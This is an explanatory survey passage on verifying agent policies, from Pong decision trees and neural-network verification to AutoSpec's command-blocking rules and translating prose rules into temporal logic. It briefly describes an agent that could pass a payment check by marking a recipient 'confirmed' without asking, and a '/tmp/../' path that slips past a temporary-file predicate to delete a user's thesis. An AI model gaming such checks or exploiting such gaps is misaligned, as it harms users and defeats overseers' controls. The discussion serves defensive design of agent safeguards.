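The 769-node tree for Atari Pong contains 384 tests and 385 final actions. A patient person could trace a single decision, because it uses only the tests along one path, but would have to keep hundreds of paths in mind to know how the policy behaves in general. Kohler and colleagues made this criticism of VIPER in 2024. They accept that anyone can extract the rules behind a particular action, but argue that people can't work through deep trees themselves, so the trees lack simulatability in Lipton's original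 sense.

Kohler and colleagues developed a method that produces much smaller trees and writes them as short Python programs. In their program for Pong, one of the six tests used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two positions are almost perfectly correlated in the normal game, so the policy scored well. Relying on the opponent's position causes trouble in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. After the researchers changed the test to use the ball's position, the policy played well in both versions.

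A person found this fault by reading. A solver could have proved that the policy never loses the normal game without revealing that it watched the wrong object. But in toy Pong, the solver found a fault that a reader might easily have missed among 31 nodes, so each kind of check can catch mistakes that the other misses.

In the same study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods, which did not include VIPER, and gave the short programs the highest ratings. They did not have to predict a policy's actions, so as with the ratings of AutoSpec's rules, we don't know how well they understood the programs.

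Studies with people are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measures of interpretability that a computer can calculate. They wrote policies as plain Python programs and measured how long each took to choose an action and how much space its code occupied. They compared both measures with the time a verification program needs to check the policy. For each environment, they generated 500 random queries, such as whether a simulated lunar lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. They timed verification only for small neural networks and counted only queries where the answer was no. Networks that were slower to run or took up more space also took longer to verify.

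Verification time is a doubtful proxy for human understanding because it depends on the software as well as the policy. Kohler and colleagues point out that Bastani and colleagues used different verification tools for trees and networks, so the difference in speed partly reflects the tools. Random queries also show how quickly a policy can be checked, but not whether the properties being checked matter to anyone. The 2025 paper calls designing queries that cover all risks an open problem, even for environments this simple.

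### Making trees small enough to read

Limiting a decision tree's size from the start can keep it readable. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, allowed at most 16 leaves (final actions). Trees this small can match neural networks on some tasks but do much worse on others. On a version of cart-pole, the best tree scored 494, about the same as the best network at 493. On a task with a swinging pendulum, where scores closer to zero are better, the best tree scored −207 and the best network −149.

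Another way is to train a large tree and cut it down, which is called *pruning*. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Its most successful method removes the parts of the tree that the policy uses least, runs the smaller tree, and undoes the cut if the average reward falls too far. On cart-pole, one pruning step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. On a lunar-landing task, the average score was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116, and 206 with 32. Scores varied so much between attempts that small differences mean little, but the 32-leaf tree clearly kept much of the performance.

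Ringer and Tokic did not check whether people understood the smaller trees. They accept that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of readability, since a larger tree with clear tests could be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure tests.

Pruning by use could also remove a branch that a proof needs. The extra test that repaired toy Pong applies only in an unusual group of states, so the policy would rarely use that branch. The tree had already played perfectly in tests without it, so a check on average reward would probably allow its removal, and the counterexample would then return. A developer would have to run the solver again after pruning, because the old proof doesn't apply to the pruned tree.

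### Proofs for neural networks

Trees can lose too much performance on difficult tasks. For a simulated two-legged walker, Ringer and Tokic's tree with up to 1,024 leaves scored 1,815, less than half of its teacher network's 3,917. A developer may therefore want to keep the network and verify it directly.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from proofs about a whole course of action. A proof about a single decision might show that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses to go forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. Such a proof needs no model of the environment, because it concerns only the network's response to a range of inputs.

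A verification program can search that range for an input that leads to the wrong action. It can also calculate bounds that the network's outputs can't exceed, and check whether any output within them would be unsafe. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the program splits the input range into smaller pieces and calculates bounds for each. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the network.

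A proof that the robot never crashes must also track the effects of its actions over many steps, so it needs a model of the environment. Any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step, and the calculation may soon include crashes that could never happen. Marzari and colleagues call this growing difficulty the main obstacle. Researchers can save time by giving up certainty. On one benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that led to unsafe actions, while a sampling method found about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds.

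Policies with memory are harder still to verify, because their actions depend on everything that has happened so far. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that current methods can't effectively verify such policies in reinforcement learning. Marzari and colleagues also list verifying Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as an open problem. Many existing tools aren't suited to the mathematics of attention, and Transformers work with histories of varying length.

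An annual competition shows roughly what sizes of network verification tools can attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a standard benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance whose networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The networks in two benchmarks on certifying controllers have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs, and those in a benchmark of image-processing Transformers have up to 76,000 parameters. One image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters, so size isn't the only difficulty. Verifying an image classifier typically means checking the effect of small changes to a single picture, which is a much narrower problem than checking a policy's behaviour over time.

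Even after a proof is complete, a network can behave slightly differently on a computer than the proof assumes. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. Rounding can change the outcome when a network is close to the boundary between two outcomes. The verification tools can also contain errors, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

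### Proof and prose compared

| | Verified policy | Written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The code fixes the action in every state | A language model interprets the text and may ignore it |
| Unseen cases | The proof covers every case in the stated range | Tests give evidence about similar cases |
| Who writes the specification | An engineer, before the proof | Often nobody, so reviewers use their own judgment |
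| Range of tasks | Mostly games and control problems with few inputs | Almost anything a language model can attempt |
| Cost | Expert work at the start, then sometimes seconds per check | Cheap to write, expensive to test well |
| What a non-specialist can check | Whether the property sounds right in plain language | What the text advises |

Formal verification takes more work up front but can make later checks fast. Bastani and colleagues could recheck their toy Pong tree in seconds after changing it, but only because they had already described the game and the property in logic. A developer can change a playbook entry in a minute, but may then need about 3,000 runs to detect a five-point effect on success. Verification tools may be getting easier to build, though someone still has to decide what they should prove. According to Ladner and colleagues, two people using Claude Code, an AI programming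 assistant, took two months to build the tool that came second in the 2026 competition.

A compliance officer can read a playbook but can't rely on the agent to follow it. With a verified policy, she could rely on the result, but she probably couldn't read the formula behind it and would have to trust an engineer's explanation of what it means.

### Why nobody can verify a playbook by itself

A playbook is only part of an agent's policy, because the agent's actions also depend on the model's weights. A proof about the agent would therefore have to cover the playbook and the model together.

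Formally verifying a large language model's behavior is far beyond current methods. The model is a Transformer with billions of parameters, and an agent's input includes a long history of its own earlier actions. A company that rents the model doesn't have the weights that a verification program would need to examine. If the provider updated the model, any proof about the old version would no longer apply.

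It is also hard to specify which inputs the proof should cover. The cart had infinitely many states, but the proof took only two lines because "every distance from 4 to 10 metres" is a precise range that a solver can treat as a single case. There is no similar way to write "every message in which a customer asks for a payment". A customer can ask in countless ways, including sarcastically or in a forwarded email, and people may disagree about whether a message is a request at all.

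Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by turning a lesson into a rule that an ordinary program enforces, but any proof then applies to the program, not to the lesson as the agent wrote it.

### When the proof is right and the system still fails

Defenders of written guidance can fairly reply that a proof is only as reliable as its specification and its model of the environment. Suppose the real cart slides another metre after braking. It starts 4 metres from the wall, drives 3 metres, brakes 1 metre from the wall and slides into it. The proof contains no mistake, but its environment model left out the slide. A few tests on a real track would probably have revealed the problem.

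The specification was also incomplete. It required only that the cart never hit the wall, so a cart that never moved would satisfy it. An engineer could add that the cart must come within 4 metres of the wall, but only if she thinks of it. In a complicated system, she may not notice a missing requirement until something goes wrong.

The payments agent has the same problem. "Never pay an unconfirmed recipient" sounds precise, but a program needs a yes-or-no test for whether a recipient is confirmed. If the test looks for a mark in the payment record, an agent that adds the mark without asking the customer will pass. The officer and the engineer at least have to discuss what "confirmed" means before they can prove anything, whereas a playbook can leave the word undefined for years. But if they choose the wrong test, the proof may lead them to trust the system more than they should.

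For many tasks, such as researching a question on the web or answering a complaint tactfully, there isn't even a flawed specification to start from. Nobody has a formula for a tactful answer, and nobody can model every website the agent might visit or every customer who might write to it. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume a known or accurately approximated environment, which is often unrealistic even for robots. Written guidance can still help with such tasks, because people can give useful advice about a situation they couldn't describe in logic.

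## Turning learned lessons into rules a program can check

Some lessons can take a form that people can read and a program can evaluate. One example is the rule about deleting files from AutoSpec, Ma and colleagues' program for revising safety rules. In prose, it would be:

Block commands that destroy files, unless the files are temporary.

As a logical formula, it is:

r(e) = destructive_os_inst(e) ∧ ¬is_temp_file(e)

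Here e is one event in a trajectory, such as a command the agent is about to run. The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". When r(e) is true, the rule *fires* and a program blocks the command. The same rule in Python code could be:

```
def fires(e):
    return destructive_os_inst(e) and not is_temp_file(e)
```

An agent may ignore a lesson written in prose, but it can't bypass the same lesson written as code if every command has to pass through the program first. The rule's two parts are *predicates*, small programs that each return yes or no for an event.

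### How AutoSpec revises a rule

AutoSpec starts with safety rules written by experts and trajectories that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It counts a trajectory as unsafe if any rule fires on any event in it. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current rules on the labelled trajectories. Collect the false alarms (safe trajectories that a rule flags) and the misses (unsafe trajectories that no rule flags).
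2. Find the predicates that best separate the misses from the false alarms.
3. Use those predicates to generate edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, drop a condition, or add another rule.
4. Score each edited set of rules on the labelled trajectories, and keep the best one if it beats the current set.

The program stops when the score reaches a target, when no edit improves it, or after a fixed number of rounds.

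The second step uses *inductive logic programming*, a type of machine learning that finds logical rules in examples. It looks for the simplest combination of predicates that holds in every miss and in no false alarm. Suppose a rule for the payments agent has made these four mistakes:

| Trajectory | New recipient | Over £1,000 | Sent at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | yes | yes | no |
| Miss | yes | yes | yes |
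| False alarm | yes | no | yes |
| False alarm | no | yes | no |

Separating the misses from the false alarms takes two predicates together, "new recipient" and "over £1,000". AutoSpec would then try edits that use those two predicates. It has 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of agent, so trying every combination with every edit would take too long.

In the file example, the original rule blocks every destructive command. This causes false alarms when an agent deletes temporary files, so AutoSpec adds the exception. The rule still misses deletions made with shutil.rmtree, a Python command that removes a whole folder, so AutoSpec adds a second branch:

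r₂(e) = r(e) ∨ uses_shutil_rmtree(e)

The sign ∨ means "or". The exception for temporary files applies only to the first branch, so the program now blocks shutil.rmtree even on a temporary folder. A careful reader can see this in the formula, but someone relying on the old prose version would misunderstand the rule.

### How accurate the revised rules are

Ma and colleagues used 291 trajectories, of which 191 came from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots. They report F1, a score that combines two measures:

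precision = unsafe trajectories flagged / all trajectories flagged

recall = unsafe trajectories flagged / all unsafe trajectories

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

| Method | F1, code | F1, household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules, unrevised | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without inductive logic programming | 0.480 | 0.667 |
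| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0.933 |

For code, the expert rules raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe trajectory. For robots, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe trajectories.

AutoSpec's scores of 0.980 and 0.933 are probably too high. Ma and colleagues say they come from trajectories that were not used for revision, but the robot test includes all 52 unsafe trajectories in the collection, which would leave no unsafe ones for the revision to learn from. The paper also reports the same two scores for the trajectories that were used for revision.

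Ma and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, revising the rules on 70% of the tasks and testing them on the other 30%, which stood in for tasks that arrive later. For code, F1 was 0.973 on the initial tasks and 0.957 on the later ones. For robots, it was 0.889 and 0.842. On the later robot tasks, one alarm in five was false, and the rules missed one unsafe trajectory in nine. The code test may still have been easy, because the model that wrote the safe examples had been told to avoid triggering the security predicates.

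The last step of each round, which Ma and colleagues call "verification", only checks whether the score on labelled examples has improved. Unlike a proof about a decision tree, this check guarantees nothing about unlabelled commands.

### Choosing rules by their length

*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also turns lessons into symbols, but it uses the symbols to choose lessons rather than to enforce them. Its agent answers questions by calling tools. In one failure, the agent asked a tool directly for the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev, and the tool found no data. A language model compared this trajectory with a correct one and wrote a rule to look up the relatives in between first.

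RIMRULE keeps a new rule only if the agent does better on the same task with the rule in its prompt. This is stronger evidence than ExpeL's votes, although one improvement on one task could be due to chance. A model then translates each rule into five fields with fixed vocabularies: the topic, the circumstances, the action, how binding the rule is, and the type of tool.

To decide which rules to keep, Gao and colleagues use *minimum description length*, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that makes the account and the remaining errors shortest together. They minimise

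α × total length of the rules − [k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)]

where n is the number of failures in training, k is how many of them the rules correct, and α sets the price of each symbol. Suppose there are ten rules of ten symbols each, 100 failures, and α = 0.2:

| Rules kept | Failures corrected | Cost of rules | Cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 80 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
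| All but rule A | 79 | 18.0 | 51.4 | 69.4 |
| All but rule B | 70 | 18.0 | 61.1 | 79.1 |

The program deletes rule A because the formula gives more weight to the symbols saved than to the one failure the rule corrects. It keeps rule B. The formula works this way only if the rules correct more than half of the failures. It assigns the same penalty to correcting 20 failures out of 100 as to correcting 80, so below half it would reward deleting useful rules. Gao and colleagues say this doesn't happen in practice, because the procedure starts with rules that already perform well.

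They tested the method on ToolHop, whose questions need several tool calls, and BFCL, where choosing the right tool is the main difficulty. These are success rates in percent for the small model Llama 3.2:

| What the agent had | ToolHop | ToolHop, new tools | BFCL | BFCL, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 26.5 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| All the rules written | 27.6 | 42.1 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
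| Rules left after selection | 31.1 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 48.5 |

Selection cut the number of rules from 72 to 67 on ToolHop and from 151 to 121 on BFCL. The test sets are small, so the eight-point gain on ToolHop's new tools is about four tasks out of 51. But when Gao and colleagues gave rules learned from two models to four models on both benchmarks, success rose in 15 of 16 comparisons.

The agent itself reads the rules in prose. A program uses the symbols to help choose which rules to keep and which to retrieve for a task, but no program enforces the rules. Gao and colleagues did not try symbolic enforcement because they consider it too brittle for messy requests. The agent can therefore ignore or misread a RIMRULE lesson like any other.

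The symbols also leave out much of the rules' content. Four of the published BFCL rules have identical symbolic forms, though one is to prefer a general web search over a news tool and another is to browse options before booking one. In the ToolHop list, one rule is to look up a grandfather directly with a genealogy tool, while another is to go through each parent in turn. Both are marked mandatory, and both have the action "decompose query". A program that compared only the symbols would have trouble detecting that these two rules conflict.

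### Prose inside a tree, and rules written as code

The LLM-Symbolic Programs that sorted *Palworld* creatures use a decision tree. Code controls the branches, and a language model's answer to a written instruction determines which branch comes next.

Wang and colleagues build a tree by having a model summarise labelled examples as an instruction. The program then finds the branch with the most errors, and the model writes a further instruction from the examples that reached that branch. On nine text tasks with GPT-3.5, an older model, the trees were right 77.3% of the time on average, compared with 72.4% for the best method that put everything into one prompt.

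A program can check that every answer leads to a branch, and record which path the model took. If the payments agent used such a tree, the compliance officer could see that it had answered "no" to "Is this recipient new?" and correct that step. But the program can't check whether an answer is right. If each answer is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, three in a row will all be right only about 86% of the time.

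Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, take the language model out of the final decision altogether. In their method, CLIPPER, a coding model writes a rule as a Python function that answers yes or no. The program draws up to 100 labelled examples for each rule, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly. It then tests the new rule on all the training data and gives it a weight:

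weight = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))

Here p and q measure how many positive and negative examples the rule matches, counting difficult examples more heavily, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A rule with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.55. To classify a new case, the program adds the weights of all matching rules to a default weight and outputs yes if the total is positive.

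Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, an older method that searches for rules without a language model. On tables of data, such as records of bank customers, their error rates were close. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4% when both used 100 examples at a time, but SLIPPER's fell to 22.0% when it could search all of them. On text, such as product reviews and spam, CLIPPER's error rate was much lower than SLIPPER's, at 16.4% against 26.0% with 750 training examples.

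The median number of rules ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 across setups, so a person could read a typical set in a few minutes. Predicting the set's answer is harder, because several weighted rules may apply to the same case. Kumar and colleagues started from labelled data rather than an agent's own experience. Their results show that models can write short, exact rules, but not that the lessons in a playbook could be converted into such rules intact.

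CLIPPER's error rate rose from 22.7% to 23.8% when Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in the tables with meaningless labels. The model evidently uses what a name suggests, which helps only if the name is accurate.

### Whether a predicate matches its name

The formula for the file rule depends on is_temp_file, and most readers will assume that this predicate recognises temporary files. A programmer might have written it like this:

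```
def is_temp_file(e):
    return e.path.startswith("/tmp/")
```

Many computers keep temporary files in a folder called /tmp. The path /tmp/../home/anna/thesis.docx starts with /tmp/, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to Anna's thesis. The predicate still returns true and the rule lets the agent delete the thesis, which a reviewer could not tell from the formula.

This code is invented, but AutoSpec's examples contain similar gaps. In one, the predicate for destructive commands didn't cover shutil.rmtree. In another, the predicate for network calls missed a script that reached the network by starting a second program. AutoSpec can find such gaps only when someone has labelled a trajectory that exposes them.

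Predicates are at least much faster to test than lessons. A developer can write a list of file paths with the correct answer for each, then run the predicate on all of them in a fraction of a second.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

AutoSpec can combine only the predicates it has, and each rule checks one event at a time, so it can miss dangers that arise from a sequence of events. Reading a password and contacting an outside computer may each be harmless, but an agent that does one and then the other could be leaking the password. Ma and colleagues say that a predicate can take earlier events into account, but a programmer has to build that in. They leave rules that directly express the order of events to future work.

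Whether an action is allowed often depends on what happened before it. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces policies for agents through the operating system. Of the 607 policies in its collection, 28% needed a condition about earlier events and 35% needed an exception. *ActPlane* has notation for both.

Many lessons don't fit any vocabulary of this kind. A program can block a payment to an unconfirmed recipient, but it can't readily check whether an agent has "considered that the answer might be in earlier observations", as one of ExpeL's lessons advises. Enforceable rules mostly suit prohibitions, required checks and fixed responses. Advice about how to search or reason usually has to stay in prose.

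### Errors in translating prose into logic

Some instructions are easy to turn into rules a program can check. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant that must close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. The program reads each window's position and issues a command to close any that are more than 20% open. This is easy to program because the instruction already contains the number and names something the car can measure.

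"Confirm the recipient before sending a payment" is harder. *Temporal logic* is a notation for statements about the order of events. In it, A W B means that A stays true until B happens, or forever if B never happens. One translation is

¬send W confirm

This forbids any payment until the agent has confirmed someone. After a single confirmation, the agent may pay anyone. A stricter version applies to each recipient r separately:

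¬send(r) W confirm(r)

Now the agent has to confirm every recipient, but only once. The officer may have wanted a fresh check before each payment, which neither formula requires. Both formulas are valid temporal logic, so a program that checks only the grammar would accept either.

In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built to translate instructions into logical formulas produced grammatical formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. The general-purpose models it was compared with, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse, though they are now old. A newer model, GPT-5.2, still got between 50% and 65% of formulas wrong in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026). It did worst on the formulas with the simplest structure, where the instruction was six words long and the task was almost only to arrange the logical operators correctly.

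Error rates depend heavily on the instruction. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models each translated 15 requirements. They succeeded on the first try about 75% of the time on average, but the rate for individual requirements ranged from 100% for two of them to 17% for the hardest. A developer therefore can't use a benchmark average to predict how well a model will translate a particular playbook.

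The same gap appears in mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One system's translations passed Lean's checks 87.2% of the time but kept the meaning only 57.7% of the time. Human reviewers attributed most of that gap to translation errors and the rest to an overly strict grader. More translations passed when the system could see Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional ones still had the wrong meaning.

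In *ActPlane*, GPT-5.5 turned all 607 policies into rules that the system accepted, at under three cents each, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer. But acceptance shows only that the rules are well formed. And researchers had already judged these policies enforceable, so the result doesn't show how many of an agent's lessons could become rules.

Even a formula with the right structure may refer to the wrong things. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the instruction "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." A translator can easily produce "eventually 1, and after that eventually 2", where 1 and 2 stand for the two actions. To run this, a program also has to know that "find" corresponds to the robot's search command, "bookbag" to its object backpack, and "shipping" to its location loading_dock. *GinSign* trains a model to choose these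 matches from a list of the system's own terms. With this model, 95.5% of complete formulas were logically equivalent to the correct ones, about 1.4 times the rate of the best earlier method. The list helps by limiting the choices, but it has to contain the right term.

Translating a formal rule back into prose can help catch errors. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model describes each rule without seeing the original instruction, and the system compares the description with that instruction. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a similar check to decide which rules a person should review. For the payments agent, the first formula might be translated back as "Make no payments until a recipient has been confirmed", and the officer could see that this is too weak.

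Translating back can't reveal a faulty predicate, though. A model given only the name is_temp_file will write "temporary file", whatever the code behind it does, so the developer still has to test the predicates separately.

### An attempt to verify skills

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes a way to prove something about a skill without first translating its prose. A skill often contains scripts as well as instructions. It would also declare its *capabilities*, the kinds of action it may take, such as reading files or contacting the internet. The property to prove is

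capabilities that appear in the trajectory ⊆ capabilities declared

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right.

An analysis program works out every kind of effect the scripts could have, without running them. If it can't tell exactly, it overestimates the effects, so it may reject a safe script but shouldn't approve an unsafe one. A gate inspects every tool call the language model makes and rejects any that needs an undeclared capability. A solver then searches for sequences of calls, up to a fixed length, that would break the rules. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences to cover, because each call can use one of the ten or fall outside them.

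Metere's method treats the model as an opponent that might request anything and relies on the gate to stop it, instead of trying to verify it. This avoids having to prove how a model interprets text, but it also narrows the guarantee. Metere has released code with 53 tests and a demonstration on one sample skill, which shows that the parts run but not how well the method would work on the varied skills that people publish.

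For the payments agent, such a proof could rule out deleting files or contacting an unknown website, but it couldn't rule out paying the wrong person, because the skill has to declare sending payments as a capability. The instruction to confirm the recipient is in the skill's prose, which the proof doesn't cover.
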